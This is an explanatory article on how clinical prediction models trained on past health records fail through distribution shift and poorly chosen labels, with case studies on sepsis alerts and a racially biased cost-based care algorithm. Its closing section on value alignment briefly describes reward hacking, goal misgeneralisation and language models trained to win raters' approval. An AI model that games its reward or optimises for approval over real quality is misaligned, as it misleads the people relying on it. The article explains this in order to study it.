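# Distribution shift and goal mismatch in clinical AI trained on retrospective data

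## What a model learns from past patient records

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates a patient's risk from facts about them. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* describes two established examples: EuroSCORE, which estimates the chance of dying after heart surgery, and QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. Many newer models use machine learning, in which a computer finds the pattern that links facts to outcomes in many examples. The examples mostly come from retrospective data, which are records that hospitals collected during past care for purposes other than training the model. Much of this data is in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of a patient's measurements, orders, treatments, notes and billing codes.

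A model can fit past patient records very well and still work badly for patients, for two reasons. One is distribution shift, where the patients and practices in the setting where the model is used differ from those in the records. The other is goal mismatch, where the recorded outcome differs from what care is meant to achieve. The two look alike on the ward because both make risk estimates misleading, but more data helps only with distribution shift.

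### From records to a model

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs a relatively simple model called the Care Assessment Needs score, which is studied in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). The model covers more than five million veterans in primary care and estimates each one's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Its inputs, also called features or covariates, include age, diagnoses, prescriptions, blood tests, pulse, blood pressure and recent visits. The label, the recorded value that the model learns to predict, is whether the veteran was hospitalized or died in those 90 days. Each training example pairs a veteran's inputs on one date with the label recorded later.

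Training then looks for the weights on the inputs that minimise the average prediction error. Suppose 100 past veterans had identical inputs, and 20 of them went into hospital or died. Those 20 are labelled 1 and the rest 0. The model gives all 100 the same prediction, and each error is the squared difference between prediction and label. Predicting 0 gives an average error of 0.20, predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, and predicting 0.2 gives 0.16, the lowest possible. In the notation of *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the expected value of (g(x) − y)², where x is the inputs, y is the label and g is the model with those parameters. Training for yes-or-no outcomes often maximises the likelihood of the observed results instead, and the best prediction in this example is still 0.2. Either way, a well-trained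 model predicts roughly the share of past patients with similar inputs who had the label.

A clinician must choose an action that will benefit the patient in front of her, but the average error measures neither actions nor their benefits. It gives the same weight to an error about a patient nobody could have helped as to an error about one whom a day's warning would have helped greatly. Even a correct risk estimate of 20% doesn't show whether a hospital bed, a drug or a phone call would lower the risk.

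### One question that separates the two gaps

If a model's errors would disappear once it was trained on unlimited accurate records of patients at the hospital that will use it, right up to the day of use, the problem is distribution shift. If the model would still mislead clinicians after that training, the problem is goal mismatch.

Developers of skin cancer screening models commonly use biopsy results as labels, and a biopsy is a very good test. But *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) points out that Black patients in the United States typically receive their diagnosis at a later stage than white patients, so early cancers in Black patients may be scarce in the data. More records from the same clinics would have the same gap. The clinician wants to know what diagnosis a patient would receive if testing were equally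 timely for everyone, and no clinic has records of that. Tal argues that this is the normal situation in medicine, because doctors usually want to compare patients as if all had received the same care, while labels can only reflect the care each one actually got. Even perfectly accurate labels would therefore leave the problem in place. There are also cruder mismatches, such as using the cost of care as a proxy for illness, where a better label can fix much of the problem.

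"Accurate" in the question excludes ordinary mistakes, such as a clerk entering a positive test as negative. "Unlimited" and "up to the day of use" are idealisations. In practice, nobody closes the shift gap permanently, because no hospital has next winter's records.

Tal argues that labels only stand in for the quantity decision makers care about, so matching them overstates how well a model does its job. One could object that prediction models were never meant to describe hypothetical worlds, and that a model is accurate if it matches accurate labels. Whether Tal is right depends on what the model is used for. A manager staffing next week's beds needs to know how many admissions will actually occur, even if unequal care affects that number, so the label is the quantity she cares about. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs information that the same label doesn't contain. Goal mismatch therefore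 depends on both the model and the decision it supports. Where people disagree about the goal itself, it becomes a matter of value alignment, which means making a system's behaviour serve the aims and values of the people it affects.

Both gaps appeared in the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment is very important. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers counted every case that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and they placed its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Billing habits differ between hospitals, so the label had a different meaning at customers' hospitals than in Epic's training data. This is distribution shift, and training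 on the customer's own records would address it. The choice of onset is a goal mismatch. An alert is meant to come before clinicians recognise sepsis, but even with more local records, the model would still learn to predict the cases they had recognised, at the time they recognised them.

Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance.) Because they changed the patients, the definition and the timing at once, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

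Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, later ran a test fairly close to this thought experiment. It trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 of its own encounters, then ran it for some six months on 198,494 new ones without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, detected no drift over that period. But the number of patients with sepsis depended heavily on the definition used, and training on local records had not settled which patients the alert should find. The consensus definition common in research, on which the hospitals had trained the model, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. A surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and one adapted from Medicare's quality measure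 gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94.

### Three ways the data can shift

Statisticians classify distribution shift by what changes. Here, P(x) is the mix of inputs among patients, P(y) is how often the outcome occurs, and P(y|x) is the risk of the outcome in patients with given inputs.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the frequency of office visits, telephone consultations, hospital stays and blood tests at the VA changed. Kolla and colleagues found marked changes in 19 of the score's inputs between 2016 and 2020, most of them in the last year of that period. Veterans' average age and burden of other illnesses barely changed.

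**Label shift** is a change in P(y). Over the same years, the share of veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model's average prediction was 3.7% at both the start and the end.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), so that the same inputs carry a different risk. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Older assays came back positive almost exclusively after a heart attack, but newer high-sensitivity assays can be positive in various conditions. A model trained on the old assay will therefore overestimate the risk of a heart attack when the new one is positive. Concept shift also led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020, after the relationship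 between fever and bacterial sepsis changed.

Papers name these shifts differently, so it is safer to look for the formula than the name. Chen and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y|x), which is concept shift in the terms above. Others write "concept drift", and *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* uses "case-mix shift", "event rate shift" and "predictor–outcome association shift" for the three.

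Shifts in P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) also do not occur separately. The overall frequency of an outcome, P(y), is the risk at each set of inputs, P(y|x), averaged over the mix of inputs, P(x), so it cannot change unless one of the other two does. This makes causes hard to identify. In a study by Kolla and colleagues, the share of veterans in the highest-scoring tenth who went on to have the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. They list the shifted inputs among the contributors, but refitting the model without those inputs did not reduce the deterioration, which counts somewhat against that explanation. They did not measure changes in P(y|x).

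A shift can cause modest harm per patient that adds up across many patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the ageing model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised false alarms on seven more of the 89 without it.

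The recorded rate of a diagnosis can change even when the illness is no more or less common. Finlayson and colleagues report in the supplement to their letter that recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after Medicare's administrators introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. According to *Sepsis in silico*, codes for the infections that typically underlie sepsis stayed level or fell during the years when sepsis coding rose, and the likely reasons for the rise are greater awareness and financial incentives. Retraining a model on newer records would match its predictions to the new frequency of sepsis codes, but those predictions would reflect the new coding practice, which may or may not track the illness more closely.

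### Results that exist because someone ordered the test

A blood test result appears in a hospital record only if a clinician ordered the test, usually because something about the patient suggested it. The inputs to a model therefore reflect clinicians' judgements as well as patients' physiology. Agniel and colleagues, cited by Finlayson and colleagues, found that for many laboratory tests, the time of the order contributed more to a predictive model than the result did. If a hospital then adds such a test to a bundle that staff order routinely, the order no longer indicates concern, and risk scores may rise for patients who are no sicker than before.

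Developers have to decide how to handle missing results. For albumin and blood urea nitrogen, two common blood measurements, the VA score gives "no result" its own category and weight. For pulse and blood pressure, it puts unknown values in the same category as middling ones, so a veteran whom nobody examined is treated like one with an unremarkable pulse. Another option is imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate from the values that are present. Standard imputation assumes that results are missing by chance, as when a sample gets lost, or for reasons visible elsewhere in the record, such as the patient's age. Chen and colleagues warn that it fails where missingness depends on something unrecorded. One example is a doctor's impression that a patient looks well.

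A patient may get a low risk score because nobody has tested her. The low score reassures the clinician, who delays the test, which keeps the score low. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* calls this a "diagnostic deadlock" and describes it as a theoretical risk, but one that is probably inherent in most sepsis models, because almost all of them rely on laboratory data and repeated vital signs. Labels have the same weakness, since a skin lesion has a biopsy result only if someone thought it worth a biopsy. More records from the same hospital would not fix either problem, because they would just describe its ordering habits more precisely.

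### Measuring performance: 10,000 patients

The usual performance measures compare a model's output with the label. Computing them on new patients can reveal distribution shift, but it can't reveal a mismatch between the label and the goal.

Take 10,000 patients, of whom 300 have a disease, and a model that raises an alert when its score passes some threshold.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
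| Alert | 180 | 582 | 762 |
| No alert | 120 | 9,118 | 9,238 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 9,118 of 9,700, or 94%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 180 of 762, or about 24%. About three in four alerts are therefore false despite the high specificity, because patients without the disease outnumber those with it by more than 30 to 1, and wrongly flagging 6% of them produces 582 false alerts.

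In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four American health systems. At one of them, Emory Healthcare, 3.5% of encounters involved sepsis. At a sensitivity of 60%, the model had a specificity of 94% and a positive predictive value of 25% there.

PPV depends on how common the disease is. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 60 true alerts and 594 false ones, a PPV of 9%. A model can therefore have a higher specificity at one hospital but a higher PPV at another. The sepsis model had a sensitivity of 60% at both MetroHealth in Cleveland and Oregon Health & Science University, and its specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 88% at Oregon. But 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26% of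 Oregon's, because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of encounters at MetroHealth and 6.4% at Oregon.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one sick patient and one other patient, in which the sick patient has the higher score. The 300 sick patients and 9,700 others form 2.91 million pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 means that the sick patient scores higher in about 2.62 million of them. Because every pair has one of each, AUROC doesn't reflect how common the disease is or the burden of false alerts. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged.

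A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. If the 762 flagged patients above had an average predicted risk of 60%, the model would be overstating their risk by a factor of two and a half, whatever its AUROC. Real models have maintained their AUROC on new patients while predicting risk inaccurately. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUROC close to 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, although only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. The VA score's AUROC held steady through the pandemic while its predictions for the highest-risk veterans became inaccurate.

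Some scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a sepsis score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk. The same score could also mean different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

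## Choosing what the model should predict

The usual performance measures can't detect a poor label, so developers have to judge the label before they train a model. They can do this in four steps.

1. State the decision. "Find high-risk patients" is too vague. "Choose which 300 of our 10,000 patients get a dedicated nurse next year" fixes who decides, when, and what they can offer.
2. Name the outcome that patients would want the decision to improve, whether or not anyone records it.
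3. List the recorded quantities that could stand in for that outcome.
4. For each candidate, ask what besides illness moves it. The answer is usually some mix of access to care, billing, testing habits and documentation rules.

For the dedicated nurse, the outcome might be that the patient stays well enough to live at home. No database records this directly, but several recorded quantities approximate it.

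| Recorded candidate | What besides illness moves it |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | Access to care, prices, trust in doctors |
| Emergency visits and hospital stays | Whether the patient could see a doctor sooner, distance to the hospital |
| Number of diagnosed chronic conditions | How often the patient sees a clinician, billing rules that reward coding |
| Blood pressure or blood sugar | Whether anyone took the reading or ordered the test |
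| Death in hospital | How early the hospital discharges dying patients |

When a clinician's judgement is already recorded, developers tend to train models to predict it instead of the patient's outcome. Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, object that this treats clinicians' current performance as a ceiling. In their example, developers would normally train a model to predict how much arthritis a radiologist sees in a knee X-ray. Pierson and colleagues instead trained one to predict how much pain the patient reported, which narrowed racial disparities in X-ray assessment.

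### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, along with its inputs, its label and the patients' later health. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

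The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, spending the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked calibration against actual spending by race would have found almost nothing wrong.

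The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Differences in spending explain the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Less of the spending on Black patients went to inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately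 will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient. This is a goal mismatch, because more records would only improve the model's predictions of spending.

To test the label's effect, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no model has in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve at that hospital.

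Doctors' review of the scores did little to increase the share of Black patients in the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

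The paper did not name the algorithm's manufacturer, but New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner identified it in an October 2019 letter to UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, a product of its subsidiary Optum. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The researchers offered other developers free help with removing bias, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

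The study's own measure of health can also be questioned, because it counts a chronic condition only if a clinician diagnoses and records it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so accounting for missed diagnoses would probably widen the measured gap. A more serious problem is the study's underlying assumption, which Obermeyer and colleagues state openly, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. If some patients are too ill for a nurse's help to make a difference, neither cost nor a count of conditions identifies the right people. Testing the assumption would require evidence on how the programme affects different patients.

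### Sepsis labels that come too late

A label can also identify the right illness but give the wrong time for it. Many sepsis models are trained on labels derived from Sepsis-3, the consensus definition common in research. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* describes the rule developers use to find sepsis in old records. They look for a suspected infection, meaning that a clinician ordered a blood culture and gave antibiotics within a set period of each other, and for organ dysfunction, meaning a rise in a standard organ failure score within 72 hours of that suspicion. The recorded onset of sepsis therefore depends partly on when clinicians acted and when they ordered the tests used to calculate the score.

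Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, checked whether the Sepsis-3 onset time suits the decision to treat. They wrote vignettes from eight real sepsis cases and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

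Some training labels do turn positive before onset. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses a public dataset from a 2019 prediction contest, in which the label turns positive six hours before the estimated onset of sepsis. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that even a model that learned this label perfectly would first raise the alarm about an hour after clinicians wanted to start treatment.

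However, the survey used only eight cases, and because all eight patients had sepsis, it can't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have given antibiotics. The size of the gap also depends on how a team computes onset. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues placed Sepsis-3 onset at the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, a median of 4.1 hours after arrival. The median was 1.7 hours under the surveillance definition and 5.8 hours under the one adapted from Medicare's measure, partly because different patients meet each definition. Cohen, Foster and colleagues found in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024) that even small variations within Sepsis-3 markedly change how well a model appears to perform.

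One alternative is to train on the moment when clinicians started treatment. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* describes a model that predicts sepsis four hours before the attending physician decides to give antibiotics. But clinicians disagree a great deal about sepsis risk. When 26 experts assessed the same hypothetical case, their estimates ranged from 10% to 90%, according to *Providers often disagree on sepsis risk, study suggests* (Becker's Hospital Review). Clinicians have also been starting antibiotics for sepsis sooner than they did between 2013 and 2017, according to *Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management*, so a label based on treatment time would mean something different in newer records.

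The time when clinicians would treat also may not be the time when treatment helps. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* analysed 34,087 patients with suspected sepsis. About 40% had only possible sepsis. Very few of these patients developed sepsis, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because it comes from observing ordinary care, where doctors decide whom to treat quickly.

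The ideal label would be the latest time at which treatment could still change the outcome, but hospital records don't contain it. Whatever label they trained a model on, developers can still evaluate it against the decision it is supposed to improve. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's updated model at four health systems, they also measured how far its alerts preceded clinicians' first orders for antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. For correctly flagged patients, the median lead time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the systems.

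### How available data set the target

Developers often know that their label is unsuitable and use it anyway. To study how this happens, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, searched for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that built decision-support tools from the free text in health records. Ten papers met their criteria. They took each paper's clinical goal from its introduction, worked out what label that goal required, and compared it with the label the developers had used. The two did not match in three of the ten papers.

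One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official priority criteria, but it trained its model on past triage decisions, which did not always follow those criteria. Another wanted to catch depression that clinicians were missing in cancer patients, but its data labeled patients with undiagnosed depression as not depressed. A third wanted to match patients with low back pain to the best treatment. Its data showed which treatments doctors had referred patients to, but not whether those treatments worked.

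All three teams described the problem in their papers and had some idea of what better data would involve, such as relabelling referrals by hand or following back-pain patients over time. They lacked the time, money or records to do this, so they treated the dataset they already had as fixed and adjusted the goal to fit it.

The triage and depression teams had each hoped to make decisions both better and faster, and they kept the aim of making them faster. The back-pain team turned to the technical question of whether adding text from referral letters improves predictions. Researchers can answer that question with any label, as long as they use the same one throughout. All three teams could also claim a contribution to research. Yet in their abstract, the back-pain team concludes that text makes models more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", even though their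 model predicts referrals and nobody knows whether those were optimal.

Changing a goal can be reasonable, and designers often do it when they find that they misunderstood the problem. In these three cases, however, Kernahan and colleagues point out that nobody had found anything wrong with the original problem, and it remained unsolved. The papers also did not discuss whether speed was worth having without the improvement in quality. A tool that quickly reproduces old triage decisions could make their inconsistencies harder to remove.

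A defender of the three teams could reply that researchers have to publish partial results so that others can build on them. Kernahan and colleagues agree, as long as the limits are plain to someone who reads only the abstract. They also accept that ten papers from one part of the field can't show how common the problem is. They worked from published text without access to the data, so the other seven papers may have faults they could not see.

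Kernahan and colleagues recommend that the field invest in datasets designed around the clinical goal, and that developers write down what would count as success and what would end the project before they start. They also want papers to separate a tool's value to its users from its scientific value. Describing the model only by the label it predicts is a further safeguard that takes almost no effort. A model described as "predicting which treatment a doctor chose for back pain" is much harder to mistake for a treatment recommender.

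### When a proxy is good enough

Developers have good reasons to use proxies. Insurers record costs carefully for every patient, and next year's costs are available within a year or so, whereas the complications of diabetes may take a decade to appear. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable, since the programme existed partly to reduce costs. Predicting cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did it.

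*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* also notes that a more inclusive definition of sepsis gives a model more positive cases to learn from, though the added cases may be milder and harder to distinguish from other patients. The available data can also limit the choice of label. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* adjusted the Sepsis-3 definition because its dataset contained no microbiology results, and it acknowledges that the adjusted label may be less specific.

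Whether a proxy is good enough depends on its errors, which developers can measure by checking a sample of patients against a more accurate source, such as a careful review of the full chart. According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition of sepsis has a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 70%. Out of 1,000 patients with sepsis, it finds 700 and misses 300. It also wrongly includes about 300 patients without sepsis, which brings the total back to about 1,000. These errors cancel out when an agency counts cases, but they matter for a model that has to learn which patients are ill, because three in ten of its positive examples are wrong. A Swedish algorithm that applies the Sepsis-3 definition to hospital records did better, with a sensitivity of 89% and a positive predictive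 value of 88%.

Errors do the most damage when they differ between groups of patients. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are ill. If clinicians diagnose 60 of the 100 in both groups, a model trained on diagnoses will estimate the average risk at 6% instead of 10%. This is too low, but it is equally low for both groups, so neither gets lower priority than the other. If clinicians diagnose 80 in one group and 40 in the other, the model will estimate average risks of 8% and 4%, although the groups are equally ill. It will also look perfectly calibrated in both groups, because it is checked only against the diagnoses.

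The surveillance definition of sepsis identifies cardiovascular or respiratory failure by the treatments patients receive for it. Patients who have no access to intensive care, or for whom aggressive treatment is not an option, are therefore less likely to count as having sepsis.

Developers can test for such errors by comparing the better measure across groups at equal scores. In the notation of Obermeyer and colleagues, a score R is free of this bias between Black patients (B) and white patients (W) if E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], meaning that the average of Y is the same in both groups at every score. The result depends on the choice of Y. The care-management algorithm roughly passes when Y is cost but clearly fails when Y is the number of chronic conditions.

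Removing race from the inputs does not replace this test. The care-management algorithm did not use race as an input, and Balagopalan and colleagues note that models can often infer such characteristics from other data. They also warn that measuring devices can have errors. Oxygen sensors, for instance, perform poorly on patients with dark skin, so a device reading is not necessarily a fair standard for comparison.

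A proxy should also be stable. Some proxies change with billing codes or testing habits even when patients' health stays the same, as happened when Medicare changed its sepsis codes. A model trained on such a proxy will need rechecking after every such change. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2019 news report archived by the AI Incident Database that developers should routinely run tests like those of Obermeyer's group before deploying an algorithm that affects people's lives.

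### Two labels for one care-management programme

Suppose a health system has programme places for the top-scoring 3% of its primary care patients. The table compares the results of selecting them with each of Obermeyer and colleagues' three retrained models, each trained to predict a different label. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle columns give the selected patients' share of all costs or conditions.

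| Label | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable cost is a better target than total cost. A model trained on it finds more of the avoidable spending and more of the illness, and does worse only at finding patients who will be expensive for any reason. The remaining choice is between avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. For every 1,000 places, a model trained on avoidable cost would select 210 Black patients, and one trained on the number of conditions would select 267.

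Avoidable cost more closely matches what the programme does. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care. Poor access to care also raises avoidable cost, because a patient who can't get an appointment may end up in the emergency department. Black patients in the study averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for white patients. The effect of poor access would distort the label for many other decisions, but it may be useful here because extra appointments are part of what the programme offers. The label works poorly for very ill patients who stay away from hospitals, because they generate no avoidable cost until it is too late.

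The number of active chronic conditions can identify that patient if a clinician has recorded her diagnoses. But the count doesn't reflect severity, so mild high blood pressure raises it as much as kidney failure does.

On these figures, avoidable cost is the better starting point if the aim is to keep people out of hospital. The model trained on it captures 21.5% of avoidable spending, against 18.2% for the model trained on the count of conditions, and its share of chronic illness is less than two percentage points lower. Before choosing it, the health system should compare blood pressure and blood sugar between Black and white patients with equal scores. If Black patients are still clearly sicker, it could switch to the count of conditions or combine the two labels in an index, much as the manufacturer did with health and cost. The health system can't determine from the data how much avoidable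 spending it should miss to reach more people with chronic illness, because that depends on whose interests the programme is meant to serve.

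## Deciding whose values the model should serve

Whether a care-management programme should prioritise patients with avoidable costs or those with chronic illness is a question of value alignment. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) group most alignment failures into two classes in their research survey, *AI Alignment*.

In one class of goal mismatch, developers give the system the wrong objective. They train many AI systems to maximise a reward, a numerical score for the system's behaviour, and they tend to choose a reward that is easy to measure. A system can then get a high reward while doing badly by human standards, which researchers call reward hacking.

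In the other class, the objective may be right, but good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new conditions. Ji and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. During training, running to the end had always led to the coin, so both goals earned the same reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

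Goal mismatch in clinical models closely resembles the problem of training on the wrong objective. The care-management algorithm predicted spending accurately, but spending was a poor measure of who needed a nurse. Distribution shift resembles the moved-coin example, because a model that worked on past patients encounters conditions that its training data didn't cover. The two failures can be hard to tell apart in both fields. If a language model gives a harmful answer, its training may have failed to carry over to a new question, or the people who rated its answers may have rewarded similar ones.

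The comparison fails in one important respect, because a risk score pursues no goal. The CoinRun agent still ran and jumped skilfully while heading for the wrong place. When the troponin assay changes, a heart attack model simply gives estimates that are too high. The care-management algorithm produced numbers that the hospital acted on, but it did not look for ways to raise spending. The remedies for a risk score therefore lie mostly with people, who can change the label, the threshold or how they use the output.

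Language models come closer to pursuing a goal. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers train them. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Contractors then write example answers for it to imitate, and human raters rank its answers to the same question. Developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Raters' approval is a proxy for a good answer, much as cost is a proxy for illness, but here the training shapes whole recommendations to earn that approval. Ji and colleagues warn that raters' cultural backgrounds can bias the rankings, and that a single reward model may not capture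 the values of a diverse society.

### An alert threshold is a value judgement

A risk score has no effect on care until someone decides how high a risk calls for action. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating a patient who doesn't have it causes a harm H. For a patient with risk p, the expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, and the two are equal at the threshold

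p_t = H / (H + B).

*Decision curve analysis revisited*, which gives this derivation, notes that the ratio of H to B is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A threshold of 5% means that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating needlessly, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*.

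Anyone who sets a threshold therefore chooses a ratio, even without thinking about it. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's updated sepsis model, they set the alert threshold at each hospital to catch 60% of cases. A hospital using the same rule would accept roughly three or four false alerts for each true one without deciding what a missed case is worth.

Net benefit shows whether a model is useful to someone with a given threshold. It counts true positives (TP) and subtracts false positives (FP) after weighting them by their relative harm, then divides by the number of patients assessed, n:

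Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t).

The last factor equals H/B. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one needed treatment. At a threshold of 1%, it is 1/99. Analysts usually compare the model with treating everyone and with treating no one, because a hospital could do either without a model.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 300 of whom had the disease, assuming that clinicians treat every patient with an alert and nobody else.

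| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with alerts | 180 | 582 | 0.0115 | 0.0174 |
| Treat everyone | 300 | 9,700 | −0.0778 | 0.0202 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, following the alerts is as good as treating 115 sick patients per 10,000 and no healthy ones, while treating everyone does far more harm than good. At a 1% threshold, with the same model making the same errors, treating everyone is better than following the alerts, because the benefit of treating the 120 sick patients the alerts miss outweighs the harm of 9,118 extra needless treatments.

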